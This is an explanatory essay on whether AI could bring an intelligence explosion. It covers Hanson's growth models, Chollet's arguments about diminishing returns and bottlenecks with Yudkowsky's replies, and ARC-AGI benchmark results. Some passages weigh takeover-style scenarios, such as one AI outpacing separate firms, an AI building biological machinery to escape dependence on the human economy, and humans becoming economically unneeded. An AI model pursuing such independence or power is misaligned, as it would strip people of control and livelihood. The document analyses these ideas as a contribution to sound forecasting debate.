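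People could still become very rich as owners. If they keep a constant fraction of all capital, their income grows with the economy even though their wages are negligible. Wages could also rise if customers insisted on human service for certain jobs, perhaps for status. If such jobs keep an exponent of 0.05, human wages rise with world output, which doubles every 27 months instead of every 18.

### How much does the 18 months depend on the assumptions?

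The growth rate depends quite a lot on the exponents. When Hanson raised all three by a fifth, and slowed general technological progress to keep growth before machine workers the same, the new doubling time fell below six months. The reason is again the divisor. His original exponents add up to 0.77, which means that doubling every input raises output by only about 70%. Many growth models assume that doubling every input doubles output, which means that the exponents add up to 1. In that case the divisor would be zero once machines could do all the work, and the model would have no steady growth rate. Hanson assumed diminishing returns partly to avoid this.

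He also tried a version in which technology improves with experience of production, so that a faster-growing economy also improves its technology faster. Cutting the exponent on human labour from 0.25 to 0.241 shortened the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24, growth was no longer steady and kept accelerating. The results change so much when machines take over a twenty-fifth of labour's role that the model isn't much use for forecasting, and Hanson treated it only as a demonstration.

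Other assumptions probably make growth too fast, namely that new capital is ready to use as soon as someone pays for it and that it never wears out. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, an essay from the same year, Hanson (1998) was much more cautious about both delays and bottlenecks. He pointed out that the economy would gain little in the short term if generating electricity became almost free, since most of what consumers pay for is delivery. To bring very fast growth, a technology would have to raise the return on even the worst investment anyone makes, so it would have to improve almost every kind of capital. He couldn't see any single technology doing this quickly.

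Machine labour is perhaps the best candidate, because almost everything requires labour. But the essay also lists land, raw materials and regulatory approval as possible bottlenecks, and more workers don't automatically provide those. The growth model allows for such limits only through its exponents, which let other inputs make up for a scarce one, so 45% is too high if some inputs are indispensable.

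In the simple model, machines also become able to do every human job at once. In a more realistic version, Hanson ranked jobs by how large an advantage humans have in them, with machines taking the jobs with the smallest advantage first. Suppose the human advantage is three times as large in the job three-quarters of the way up the ranking as in the job one-quarter of the way up. Machines could then go from doing 25% of job types to 75% in four years, if computer prices kept halving every two years and output per person grew by 22% a year.

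### Two million years of growth

Hanson's other forecast is based on history and doesn't depend on how AI works. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised May 2000), he fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output going back to two million BC. He proposed that the economy spends most of its time in one of a few modes, each with a steady growth rate, and occasionally moves to a much faster one.

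Nobody recorded world output in the Stone Age, so the economic historian Brad De Long inferred it from population. He reasoned that people lived close to subsistence for most of history, so more output meant more people. For the period before 10,000 BC, Hanson replaced De Long's figures with two newer population estimates, of about ten thousand people two million years ago and about half a million by 750,000 BC.

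He then combined three exponential curves and gave each transition a parameter that set how sudden or gradual it was. For comparison, he added an earlier mode, the growth of the largest animal brains over 550 million years.

| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode | Next doubling time if that speed-up happened again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | – | – |
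| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 150 times | 2.1 weeks |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times | 1.3 weeks |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140 times | 2.3 weeks |

The last column is Hanson's forecast. He assumed the next speed-up would resemble one of the earlier ones, so he divided 6.3 years by each of those. He called the result "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

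The economy has never grown fast enough to double in 6.3 years, because that is the fitted curve's full industrial rate, and in the curve the move from farming to industry is very gradual and was only about half complete in 2000. A simpler approach uses Hanson's usual figure for the economy's actual doubling time, fifteen years. The speed-up from farming to industry is then only about 60 times, while the one from hunting to farming is still about 250 times. If the next speed-up falls between them, the doubling time will be between 22 and 91 days.

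This is close to Hanson's more recent forecast that the economy would double every few months after a decade of transition. In *AI Risk Again* (2023), he argued that such speeds are physically possible because a fully automated factory could already double in a few months.

### Can two transitions predict a third?

The 2000 estimate is precise mostly because Hanson chose one curve over another. He also fitted a plain sum of four exponentials, which had an average error of 1.8%, compared with 1.7% for the curve he preferred. Under that fit, the next doubling time could be anywhere from about 18 days to four years. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998), a mailing-list announcement of an early version of the work, gave a range of one month to four years, which seems to reflect better what the data can support.

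The date of the next transition is even harder to predict. If the industrial mode had lasted for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming, Hanson's preferred curve would have put the next transition in 1976 or 1996, and both years had passed when he wrote. Other ways of counting gave dates from 1963 to 2162. *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* reported an early estimate that the world economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025, which didn't happen.

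Hanson tested his method on the past, using only data up to 1900. The sum of four exponentials, the curve he liked less, predicted that output would grow by a factor of 35 by 2000, close to the actual factor of 37. His preferred curve predicted a factor of 22. It still gave nearly the same industrial doubling time with the shorter data, 6.4 years instead of 6.3, so he concluded that the method was better at predicting growth rates than dates.

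That conclusion looks doubtful now. In *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* (2000), Hal Finney, a programmer on the same mailing list, questioned the 6.3-year doubling time and thought the other curve's fifteen years more reasonable. He was also puzzled that industry would not overtake the old economy until about 2020. Under the formula, the world's growth rate at that point is the average of the two modes' rates, so the economy would double every 12.5 years. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, has since put the actual doubling time at 20 to 30 years, and even Hanson's own figure of fifteen years is slower than his curve implies. Growth should have been gradually accelerating towards the full industrial rate, but on these figures it hasn't been.

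Hanson's models also rest on very little history. World output has gone through only two such transitions, and the third speed-up in the table compares the growth of brains with the growth of an economy. A commenter in *I don't get it, seriously I do not understand*, a discussion of Hanson's 2023 forecast, objected that anyone predicting a fourth item from three needs enormous margins of error. The figures for the hunting mode depend mainly on a couple of population estimates, so if those are badly wrong, the speed-up of 250 is wrong too. Another commenter, in the debate under *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, complained that researchers on all sides, including Hanson, had rarely tested systematically how well their curves fit.

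Some people who study the same data see one long acceleration rather than separate growth modes. In their view, a larger population has more ideas, and those ideas support a still larger population. *A note on historical economic growth*, a post on the blog *Cold Takes*, tentatively prefers this reading. It finds no very strong reason for growth modes to follow any pattern in their timing or speed, but accepts Hanson's extrapolation as a reasonable best guess if they do. It argues that a dramatic acceleration this century is a serious possibility on either reading.

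Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, has a more basic objection. In *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* he asks whether a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York would kill everyone on Earth. You would answer by working out what the explosion does, and you wouldn't reject the answer because it implied an economic change faster than any on record. Shapira doesn't see how anyone can know when a trend applies without first understanding the mechanism, and once we understand it, the trend adds little.

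Hanson and Shapira debated this in 2024, and Shapira published extracts in *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*. Shapira argued that the brain stayed much the same throughout the three human modes, so output growth might accelerate sharply once AI began to improve intelligence itself. Hanson replied that many things changed in each mode, and that every transition eased some limit on growth. A better kind of mind could ease the next one, and the jump in the growth rate would already include its effect.

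This fairly answers the charge that Hanson ignores large changes, since his method predicts one. But nothing in the method explains why releasing a limit should speed growth up by 60 or 250 times rather than 5 or 5,000. His causal model doesn't help much either, since it gives a doubling time of 18 months, more than thirty times as long as the extrapolation does. Shapira, however, offers no growth rate of his own, and a commenter under his post complained that he had appealed only to uncertainty. The historical record is good evidence that the present growth rate is not fixed, but it does little to rule out AI producing something faster or more local than farming did.

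### Fast growth for everyone

Even if the world economy doubled every month, that alone wouldn't put anyone in charge of it. A company with 1% of the world's output would have to double its own output every month just to keep that share. Hanson argues that it is hard for a small part of the world to grow much faster than the whole for long, because it grows mainly by trading with everyone else. He also thinks the spread of innovations has usually mattered more to growth than their invention.

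But delays matter far more in such an economy. With a fifteen-year doubling time, a firm one year ahead of an otherwise identical rival is about 5% larger. With a one-month doubling time, it is 4,096 times as large, and even a week's lead makes it 17% larger. For the world to grow together, new methods would have to spread in days or weeks. Shapira points out that ideas would spread almost instantly inside a single large AI, which might give it an advantage over a world of separate firms. Hanson's argument depends on the spread of ideas between firms speeding up roughly as much as growth does. He may be right that it would, but that doesn't follow from the growth rates alone.

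Growing together also doesn't guarantee that humans are included. Shapira gives the example of horses, which the economy once needed and now mostly doesn't. In Hanson's own growth model, the economy also stops needing human labour, except in any jobs that customers reserve for people. Most people would then depend on their property, and on whether the machines and their owners continued to respect it.

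They might not have long to arrange this. If a law takes two years to pass, an economy that doubles monthly will be nearly 17 million times its original size by then. Hanson answers that people would see the change coming. Economists track world growth closely, and he told Shapira that the acceleration would take about five years. In *AI Risk Again*, he thought a decade was plenty of time for ordinary software testing to show whether AI systems were behaving as their owners wanted.

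In a 2000 paper, Hanson sketched a transition to an economy that doubles every 2.3 weeks. The transition first becomes noticeable in 2041, when it raises the growth rate by 6%, for instance from 4% to 4.24%, which would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary good year. The year before, the effect is less than a fifteenth as large. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did between two million BC and 2040.

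## Why does François Chollet think self-improvement levels off?

Hanson expects growth to become very fast, and mainly doubts that one project could keep it to itself. François Chollet, who created Keras, a popular software library for building neural networks, doubts that self-improvement would lead to an explosion at all. He accepts that an AI could help improve itself, but thinks each improvement makes the next one harder to find, so progress would end up steady at best.

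Chollet first argued this with a mathematical model in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012). He began with the observation that science seemed to him to advance in a straight line while its resources grew exponentially. By his figures, the number of scientists grew about tenfold every fifty years in the twentieth century, and computers had become a million times faster since 1960. Yet he didn't think physicists understood the world fifty times better in 1990 than in 1940, and he judged the stock of algorithms to be only a few times better than in 1960. He explained the gap by arguing that the first people in a field make the big, easy discoveries and leave the rest to everyone else.

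### Taking the best discoveries first

Chollet imagined a new field with 100 possible discoveries. He gave each one a random impact between 0 and 100 and, independently, a random amount of effort it would require, also between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one at a time, each with 100 points of effort to spend over a career. From the discoveries that nobody has made yet, each researcher picks the set with the most total impact that those 100 points allow.

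Over 100 runs of the simulation, the first researcher contributed 801 points of impact on average, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet called this an exponential decrease, but the figures don't fit that description. In an exponential decrease, each researcher would contribute the same fraction of what the previous one did. The second researcher contributed 39% as much as the first, so the third should have contributed about 120 points, which is about half the simulated figure.

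Total impact rising with the square root of total effort fits much better. This rule is not in Chollet's essay, but it follows from his assumptions. Suppose researchers always take the discoveries with the most impact per point of effort, and then halve the minimum ratio they accept. Twice as many discoveries now qualify. Their average impact is unchanged, but each takes twice as much effort on average, so total impact doubles while total effort quadruples. For Chollet's numbers, the rule predicts contributions of 816, 338 and 260 points, close to what he found.

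The square-root rule holds for about the first sixteen researchers, who account for nearly two-thirds of the field's total impact. The sixteenth still contributes about 100 points. If each researcher had contributed only 39% as much as the one before, the sixteenth would have contributed less than a thousandth of a point. Contributions then shrink towards zero, and no discoveries are left after about fifty researchers. Chollet correctly pointed out that a larger pool of discoveries changes only the scale of the graph, but the scale matters a great deal because it determines how long the rule holds. With a million possible discoveries, it would hold for more than 100,000 researchers.

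### Putting an AI in charge of the research

Chollet then imagined an AI that researches AI and rewrites its own code to include whatever it finds. The knowledge it accumulates makes it faster at finding more. But he assumed that the impact of its discoveries falls geometrically, and he cited his simulation as support. By the Nth discovery, the AI's rate of progress is roughly:

C × K × f_t / (ΔT × f_i^N)

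K is the impact of the first discovery, and ΔT is the time it took. C is the limit that total impact approaches, f_t measures how strongly knowledge speeds up research, and f_i is the factor by which impact shrinks from one discovery to the next. Only f_i^N keeps changing, and it grows without limit, so the rate of progress falls towards zero.

The stagnation follows entirely from Chollet's assumption that gains fall geometrically. If they do, the total gain has a ceiling that the AI can't pass however fast it works, as in the earlier example of machines whose gains halve each round. But Chollet's own simulation doesn't produce a geometric fall, so he has no support for this assumption.

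Even if Chollet were right that successive discoveries have less impact, the AI might improve enormously before it stalled. If each discovery had 1% less impact than the last, their total impact would approach 100 times that of the first. The AI's knowledge would grow almost exponentially at first, grow fastest halfway to the limit, and then begin to level off. Chollet acknowledged that progress could look exponential for a while if there were enough big discoveries to make. People living through that period would probably call it an intelligence explosion.

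Now suppose that impact falls more gently. The following calculation is original, and neither Chollet nor his critics are responsible for it. Let the nth discovery have impact n^(−a), where a is between 0 and 1, and let every discovery take the same effort. Later discoveries still add less than earlier ones, but total knowledge K has no ceiling, and after n discoveries it is roughly proportional to n^(1−a). If research speed is proportional to K, as in Chollet's model, then:

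dK/dt ∝ K^(1 − a/(1−a))

This is the feedback equation again, with p = 1 − a/(1−a). More generally, research speed might rise as K^s, so that each doubling of knowledge multiplies the speed by 2^s. Then p = s − a/(1−a), and K goes to infinity in finite time when s is greater than 1/(1−a).

| a | Knowledge over time when s = 1 | Value s must exceed for an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | grows exponentially | 1 |
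| 0.25 | grows as the cube of time | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | grows in a straight line | 2 |
| 0.75 | grows as the cube root of time | 4 |

The square-root rule corresponds to a = 0.5. An AI working through a pool of discoveries like Chollet's would therefore make linear progress, without any extra computing power, until it had used up most of the good ones. That is better than he predicted, but far from an explosion, which would require each doubling of knowledge to make research more than four times as fast. That seems hard to achieve. Chollet's model is a reasonable warning that a real feedback loop can fail to accelerate. It doesn't show whether AI research is such a case, because simulating random numbers doesn't measure a or s. Chollet said he chose uniform distributions because he had no data.

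Chollet also foresaw the objection that fields aren't fixed. The invention of the transistor, for example, made possible many new discoveries about what to do with transistors. He replied that such shifts also come from a finite pool, and that researchers use up the most important ones first, so the supply of new discoveries grows only linearly. That may be true, but he reached this conclusion by applying the same model again, without adding evidence for it.

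### Would linear progress be slow?

Chollet repeated the claim about science in a later interview, AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*. He said that science consumes exponentially more resources to produce roughly the same amount of progress, and cited a survey in which experts rated the importance of past discoveries. He thought science was a good model for a self-improving AI, though he called this his intuition and not a proof.

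His simulation doesn't explain why scientific progress would be linear. Under the square-root rule, if effort grows exponentially, total impact does too, at half the rate, until the pool runs low. For progress to be linear while effort grows exponentially, it has to depend on the logarithm of effort, so that each tenfold increase in effort adds the same amount of progress.

If science does work like that, each further step would take exponentially more effort, and an AI with fixed computing power would soon be unable to supply it through its own improvements. Chollet's conclusion about a machine improving itself in isolation would then be close to correct. But an AI industry could add computing power. By his figures, a tenfold increase in scientists accompanied fifty years of progress. If AI multiplied all the resources of science tenfold in a single year, the same law would give fifty years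 of progress in that year, even though progress per tenfold increase would be no better than before.

That example assumes that all the resources increase together, but it is much easier to run ten times as many copies of an AI scientist than to build ten times as many telescopes. Probably no one could keep multiplying resources at that pace for long, either. Still, a straight line on Chollet's graph shows what happened when inputs grew at a certain speed, and AI could change that speed.

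In 2017 Chollet predicted that intelligence would keep improving at a roughly linear rate in the age of AI. There is now some evidence against this from inside the industry. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports a very uncertain estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that progress at the AI company Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace, mostly because of help from AI. Chollet's own ambitions have also grown. According to Y Combinator's profile *Ndea*, the laboratory he co-founded in 2024 aims to bring about "unprecedented scientific progress in our lifetime". He could hold both views if he thinks AI will add resources faster than science gets harder, but in that case the historical linear trend is a poor guide to future progress.

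### Is any intelligence general?

Chollet's 2017 essay, *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, relied less on mathematics and more on his view of what intelligence is. Yudkowsky answered it almost passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by his institute, MIRI. Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist, wrote a shorter reply on the blog *Windows on Theory*. He disagreed with the title but agreed with parts of the essay, which he had expected to dislike.

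Chollet claimed that there is no such thing as general intelligence. In his view, octopuses and humans are each good at being what they are, and no problem-solving method can be good at everything. For the last point he cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no method does better than random guessing when averaged over all possible problems.

Coin flips are the easiest way to see why. Suppose all 2,048 possible sequences of eleven flips are equally likely, and the first ten flips are heads. Only two sequences begin that way, one ending in heads and the other in tails, so the last flip is still equally likely to be either. The same is true after any other ten flips. Every method of predicting the eleventh flip will therefore be right half the time on average, and a method that does better on some sequences must do worse on others.

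The theorem is true, but it has little to do with the world we live in, because most possible sequences have no pattern, while much of what happens around us does. If a real coin came up heads a thousand times in a row, you would be foolish to give even odds on the next flip. Scott Aaronson, another computer scientist, called the theorem trivial and thought citing it to establish limits on AI was not a promising sign.

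Yudkowsky showed how one method can be more general than another once we assume some regularity. A rule that always gives a 73% chance of heads is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias and poor for most others. Laplace's rule of succession instead starts at even odds and adjusts after each flip. After M heads and N tails, it puts the chance of heads at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). After 73 heads in 100 flips, that is 72.5%, almost as good as knowing the bias from the start. The same formula would also have worked for a coin with a 7% chance of heads.

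Laplace's rule also misses some patterns. If heads and tails strictly alternate, it keeps predicting about 50%, while a person soon notices the pattern and gets every flip right. Yudkowsky ranked an ideal method called Solomonoff induction far above people. It considers every pattern that a computer program could generate and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. No real computer could run it, but it gives a sense of how much better than people a method could be. Each method in the ordering works in a wider range of regular environments than the one before, and none of them violates the theorem.

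Chollet is right that even a very general mind would fail in a universe with no regularities. But the theorem applies to people as much as to machines. If it ruled out an AI much more general than a human, it would also rule out a human much more general than an octopus. Humans are much more general than octopuses, as the Moon landings show.

Chollet doesn't seem to hold the strong version of this view consistently, either. In a 2024 interview on the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast, Preposterous Universe, he said that "we are general intelligence", contrasting people with the AI of the time. By "general" he presumably meant able to adapt to new situations. That is a sensible meaning, and it is the one that matters for an intelligence explosion, but the theorem doesn't limit how adaptable a machine could become.

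### Does the environment hold the brain back?

A better argument starts from the fact that brains don't work alone. Chollet wrote that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, because it is built for a body with grasping hands, a sucking mouth and eyes in a head that turns. He also claimed that children who grow up without human culture never develop human intelligence. He concluded that you can't make a mind arbitrarily intelligent just by improving the brain, any more than you can increase a factory's output just by speeding up the conveyor belt.

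Yudkowsky replied that no serious writer he knew of thought a mind could solve problems independently of its surroundings. As for the octopus, he expected that people could learn to steer an octopus-like robot from a console, since they have learned to drive cars and fly aeroplanes, which evolution did not prepare them for either.

He answered the point about children by arguing that human babies have nearly always had other humans around them, so evolution could let the brain rely on that. Similarly, the visual cortex needs light to develop properly, even though much of its structure is innate. The human brain's need for culture doesn't show that every possible mind would need as much of it, or take as long to absorb it. A mind needs some experience before it can deal with a new problem, but getting that experience could take three decades or, as with AlphaGo Zero learning Go, three days.

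The world is harder to learn than Go, but Chollet needed to show that learning it takes a lot of experience, and he showed only that it takes some.

In *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, another AI Podcast clip from his interview, Chollet described intelligence as a meeting between a great problem-solver and a great problem. Einstein achieved what he did because he met the right problem at the right time, he said, and many equally able people may never get that chance. Barak largely agreed, writing that some individuals have profoundly influenced history, but typically not through intelligence alone.

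That seems right about people, and it is a good reason not to expect power over the world to rise in proportion to intelligence. It is less relevant to whether AI can improve AI, because a company that wants better AI will give its best system that problem, along with the computers and data to work on it.

### Does ability belong to civilisation?

Chollet thinks most of our problem-solving ability lies outside our heads, in books, computers, mathematics and institutions. He argued that no single person could build a human-level AI, and that it will take civilisation as a whole. He concluded that an AI produced this way would be no more able than any of us to build something smarter than itself. He made a similar point in Preposterous Universe, saying that a typical senior software engineer is a tremendously capable problem-solver but still couldn't invent human-level AI.

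To extend his argument from people to machines, Chollet needs to assume that no single mind can get much further on a problem than all of humanity has. Yudkowsky pointed out that this is false in chess, where the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion. He also mentioned a game that Garry Kasparov won against thousands of people, who discussed their moves on an online forum with four strong players to guide them. Thousands of brains connected by slow conversation evidently don't add up to a brain thousands of times as good. An AI might combine its efforts far more efficiently, since it could copy what it knows instead of teaching every newcomer from birth, and could work directly with its own software tools.

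These examples don't fully answer Chollet's point. Winning a chess game is much narrower than building a better AI, and both Deep Blue and Kasparov depended heavily on culture. Many people built Deep Blue, relying on an existing computer industry, and Kasparov had learned from generations of earlier players.

Chollet didn't explain why an AI would lack the same help. Developers can give it most of what people have written, and it can use the computers that people have already built, so it needn't recreate civilisation before adding to it. Barak made a simple version of this argument, which was that science would go faster if we could simulate a population of even average humans, with more people and at higher speed. His version doesn't require a lone genius or any intelligence above the human level.

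An AI's dependence on civilisation is still a strong argument against some takeoff stories, especially Yudkowsky's. He suggested that an AI able to design proteins for any purpose could build its own biological machinery and stop needing most of the human economy. That might be possible eventually, but the AI would have to accomplish a good deal in the physical world before it had any independence. Until then, a self-improving AI needs many organisations to supply its chips, electricity and repairs.

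### Hasn't civilisation been improving itself all along?

Civilisation also builds tools that help it build better tools. Chollet therefore argued that recursive self-improvement has been going on for a long time without an explosion. His examples included robots that help manufacture better robots, empires that use their power to gain more power, and investors who reinvest their profits. He claimed that no complex real-world system grows by a constant factor from one period to the next.

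That claim is much too strong. Yudkowsky thought world economic output obviously refuted it, and that even Hanson would reject it. Output has grown roughly exponentially for long stretches despite wars, shortages and bad government. But economic growth doesn't settle whether Chollet was right about science, since a growing economy also uses more workers and equipment.

His two critics disagreed about science. Barak thought scientific progress had been accelerating because scientists use its results in their own work. For example, quantum physics helped engineers build better computers, and physicists now use computers for simulations. Yudkowsky broadly accepted that recent scientific progress had been linear, but he blamed human bureaucracies and didn't expect a single unified AI to have that problem. He gave no evidence for this explanation, and an AI project running a million copies might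 well develop something like a bureaucracy too.

Yudkowsky's more convincing reply was that feedback loops differ enormously in speed, so we can learn little about a fast one from a slow one. An AI loop would resemble civilisation's only if it were about as slow and weak. Chollet gave a reason to expect something like this when he argued that improving any one part of a system soon leaves another part limiting the whole.

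### Bottlenecks

The argument of Chollet's that has lasted best is that progress runs into growing obstacles. In an interview on the AI Podcast, he imagined a device whose engine pushes harder the faster it accelerates. In theory it should reach infinite speed, but air resistance would limit it, and without air something else would. He expects the same of science. As the number of researchers grows, they spend more time keeping up with one another. Newcomers also have more to learn before they can contribute, and experiments become more expensive because researchers have already done the cheap ones.

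Some of these obstacles apply only to people. An AI doesn't need another twenty years of education each time its owners start a new copy. Others apply to AI as well. In 2024 Chollet argued that AI research isn't short of ideas, and that the expensive part is implementing them and finding out which work.

Yudkowsky accepted that bottlenecks exist but disputed Chollet's assertion that human brains had never been a significant one in designing AI. He guessed that if AI researchers thought 1,000 times as fast but had to use ordinary computers, progress might go 50 times as fast, partly because they would switch to smaller experiments that finish sooner. He thought that giving today's researchers computers 1,000 times as fast would speed up progress by a factor of five at most.

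His first guess depends heavily on those smaller experiments. If researchers spend 20% of their time waiting for computers, and faster thinking does nothing to shorten the wait, progress can never be more than five times as fast. To get a factor of 50, the wait has to be only about 2% of their time. Neither man offered any evidence on how far a clever researcher can replace large experiments with small ones.

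People still argue about this in much the same terms. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* expects friction to keep AI progress closer to linear than exponential. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* addresses one possible bottleneck, data, by arguing that better software means getting the same ability from less data and computing power. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

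Yudkowsky also noted that people often find ways around a bottleneck, which he thought was why the world economy didn't run out of wheat in the year 1200 and is still growing. Chollet would say that there is always another bottleneck. Both can be true, in which case growth would continue at a pace set by how quickly each new bottleneck is overcome. Even if AI research could never go faster than five times today's speed, fifty years of research at today's pace could be done in ten.

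## What does Chollet's measure of intelligence show about current AI?

Chollet's 2012 and 2017 essays on the intelligence explosion gave no way to measure intelligence. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defined it as how efficiently a system learns new skills and included a set of puzzles to test it. During 2026, the best AI systems went from failing almost completely at the latest version of the test to needing fewer moves than a typical person. Either the systems have become much better at learning, or their developers have become better at preparing them for tests like this.

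### Why skill is a poor measure

Researchers have usually judged AI by its skill at particular tasks, such as chess. Judging people this way works fairly well, because anyone who plays chess well must have learned it, and could presumably have learned many other things instead. But all of a chess program's skill may come from the people who wrote it. Chollet mentions ANALOGY, a program from the 1960s that solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests. Its developer had worked out how to solve such puzzles and coded the method, so a good score was better evidence of the developer's intelligence than of the program's.

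Chollet objects that a developer can give a system almost any level of skill through built-in knowledge or practice. AlphaGo Zero learned Go in three days, but it learned very little from each game. It played millions of games in that time, far more than anyone could play in a lifetime.

### What the formula measures

For a single task, Chollet's formula comes to roughly this:

skill reached × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

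Priors are what the system knew about the task beforehand, and experience is the relevant information it picks up while practising. Generalisation difficulty is how much the final test differs from the practice. A system that can pass by repeating what it practised gets no credit, however high its score. The scope is the range of tasks included in the average. Chollet chose tasks that matter to people and rejected attempts to measure every possible mind on one absolute scale.

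If two systems become equally good at the same new game, but one used 10 units of priors and experience and the other used 1,000, the formula makes the first a hundred times as intelligent on that task. In practice nobody can calculate these numbers, because the formula defines them by the length of the shortest computer program that does a job, and there is no general method for finding that program. Chollet offered the definition as a guide for building tests, and didn't claim that it was the only valid one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, seems about right in accepting that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubting that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to it.

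Chollet also ranked systems by how far they generalise. A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible game doesn't generalise at all, because its search already covers every position it could meet. Local generalisation means handling new examples of a familiar task, such as telling cats from dogs in photographs the program hasn't seen. Broad generalisation means handling unforeseen situations across a whole field of activity, as a robot would if it could walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make a cup of coffee. Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019 Chollet thought that only humans, and possibly other intelligent species, were capable of it. He also wanted test tasks to be new to a system's developers, because developers who know a task in advance can work out how to solve it and build the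 solution into the system.

### A miniature puzzle

Chollet's test is now called ARC-AGI. In its original form, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. The small example below is much easier than a real puzzle. R, G and B are colours, # is a grey wall, and dots are empty cells.

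| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | `. R . . #` | `. R R R #` |
| Example 2 | `G . . # .` | `G G G # .` |
| Test | `# . . B .` | ? |

Most people would probably answer `# B B B .`, because the colour seems to spread towards the wall until it touches it. But the rule "spread right until something stops it" also fits both examples, and would give `# . . B B`. The test is hard for a puzzle this small because the wall is on the left, where neither example has it. If the wall had stayed on the right, a system using the cruder rule would have passed.

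People find the wall rule natural because they bring certain assumptions to the puzzle. Chollet designed ARC to require only knowledge of objects, agents with goals, small numbers and basic geometry, which people have from birth according to one theory in developmental psychology. Language and facts about the world don't help. A developer who expected puzzles about spreading colours could still generate a million of them and train a system on them, but the system's skill would again come from the volume of training data.

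### Could learning efficiency explode?

Learning efficiency may have a maximum. Suppose a game follows one of 1,000 equally likely rules, and each move answers one yes-or-no question. No player can be certain of identifying the rule in fewer than ten moves, because nine answers can distinguish at most 512 possibilities. If a person needs twenty moves, even a perfect learner can be at most twice as efficient. This example follows from Chollet's way of thinking about intelligence, though it isn't his. It is a better argument for a maximum than his simulation of scientific discoveries, because it doesn't depend on how discoveries are distributed.

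The ceiling on intelligence may be far above the human level, though. Chollet saw no reason to assume in advance that human efficiency is an upper bound, and he wrote that systems with greater efficiency or a wider scope would be more intelligent than humans.

A ceiling on learning efficiency would not limit everything else. A perfect learner could still run faster, or run as a million copies that each try something different and pool their findings. Its total skill would keep growing with experience, even though the amount it learned from each observation could not improve. Chollet's definition therefore gives a reason to expect intelligence in his sense to level off, but practical returns could keep rising long afterwards.

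A system can also have the opposite combination, great skill with slow learning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's puzzlement that GPT-5.6 Sol did badly at Chollet's simple games, even though the company credits the model with solving long-standing open problems in mathematics. Such a system could perhaps greatly speed up AI research where it has plenty of earlier work to train on, but it would be less useful where nobody has done anything similar. How much AI research is of each kind is an empirical question that Chollet's definition can't settle.

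### From below 1% to 100%

ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet co-founded, now runs the test and has twice replaced it with a harder version. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, kept the coloured grids. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 3.0% on it in May 2025. OpenAI reported a score of 95.0% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in its table of scores, *Results*, in November.

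ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small turn-based games without instructions, so players have to work out the controls, the rules and the goal. The technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), measures intelligence by action efficiency, the number of moves a player needs to solve an unfamiliar game. Moves stand in for experience, so this measure is fairly close to the denominator of Chollet's formula, except that it leaves out priors.

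The scoring heavily penalizes wasted moves. As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, an AI's score on a level is the human number of moves divided by its own, squared. If a person needs 10 moves and the AI needs 100, the AI scores 1%. It gets no extra credit for beating the person. ARC Prize also planned to stop an AI after five times the human number of attempts, when a solved level would still score about 4%. The best total at launch was 0.37%, so the models must have been failing most levels rather than solving them slowly.

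| Model | Standard harness | With reasoning kept between moves |
|---|---|---|
| Best at launch (March 2026) | 0.37% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The latest standard-harness figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report on the foundation's results for the year.

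A harness is the software around a model. It sends the model the state of the game, passes on the model's chosen move and controls what the model can remember. ARC Prize uses the same standard harness for every company's models. In that harness, the model may write notes to itself, but it loses the rest of its reasoning after each move. The alternative, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses older parts of a long conversation.

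Memory makes a large difference to Astra's score. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored between 17.5% and 62.7% on the standard harness, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting. Many early reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says its own coverage did too, and that the proper comparison is 62.7% to 7.8%.

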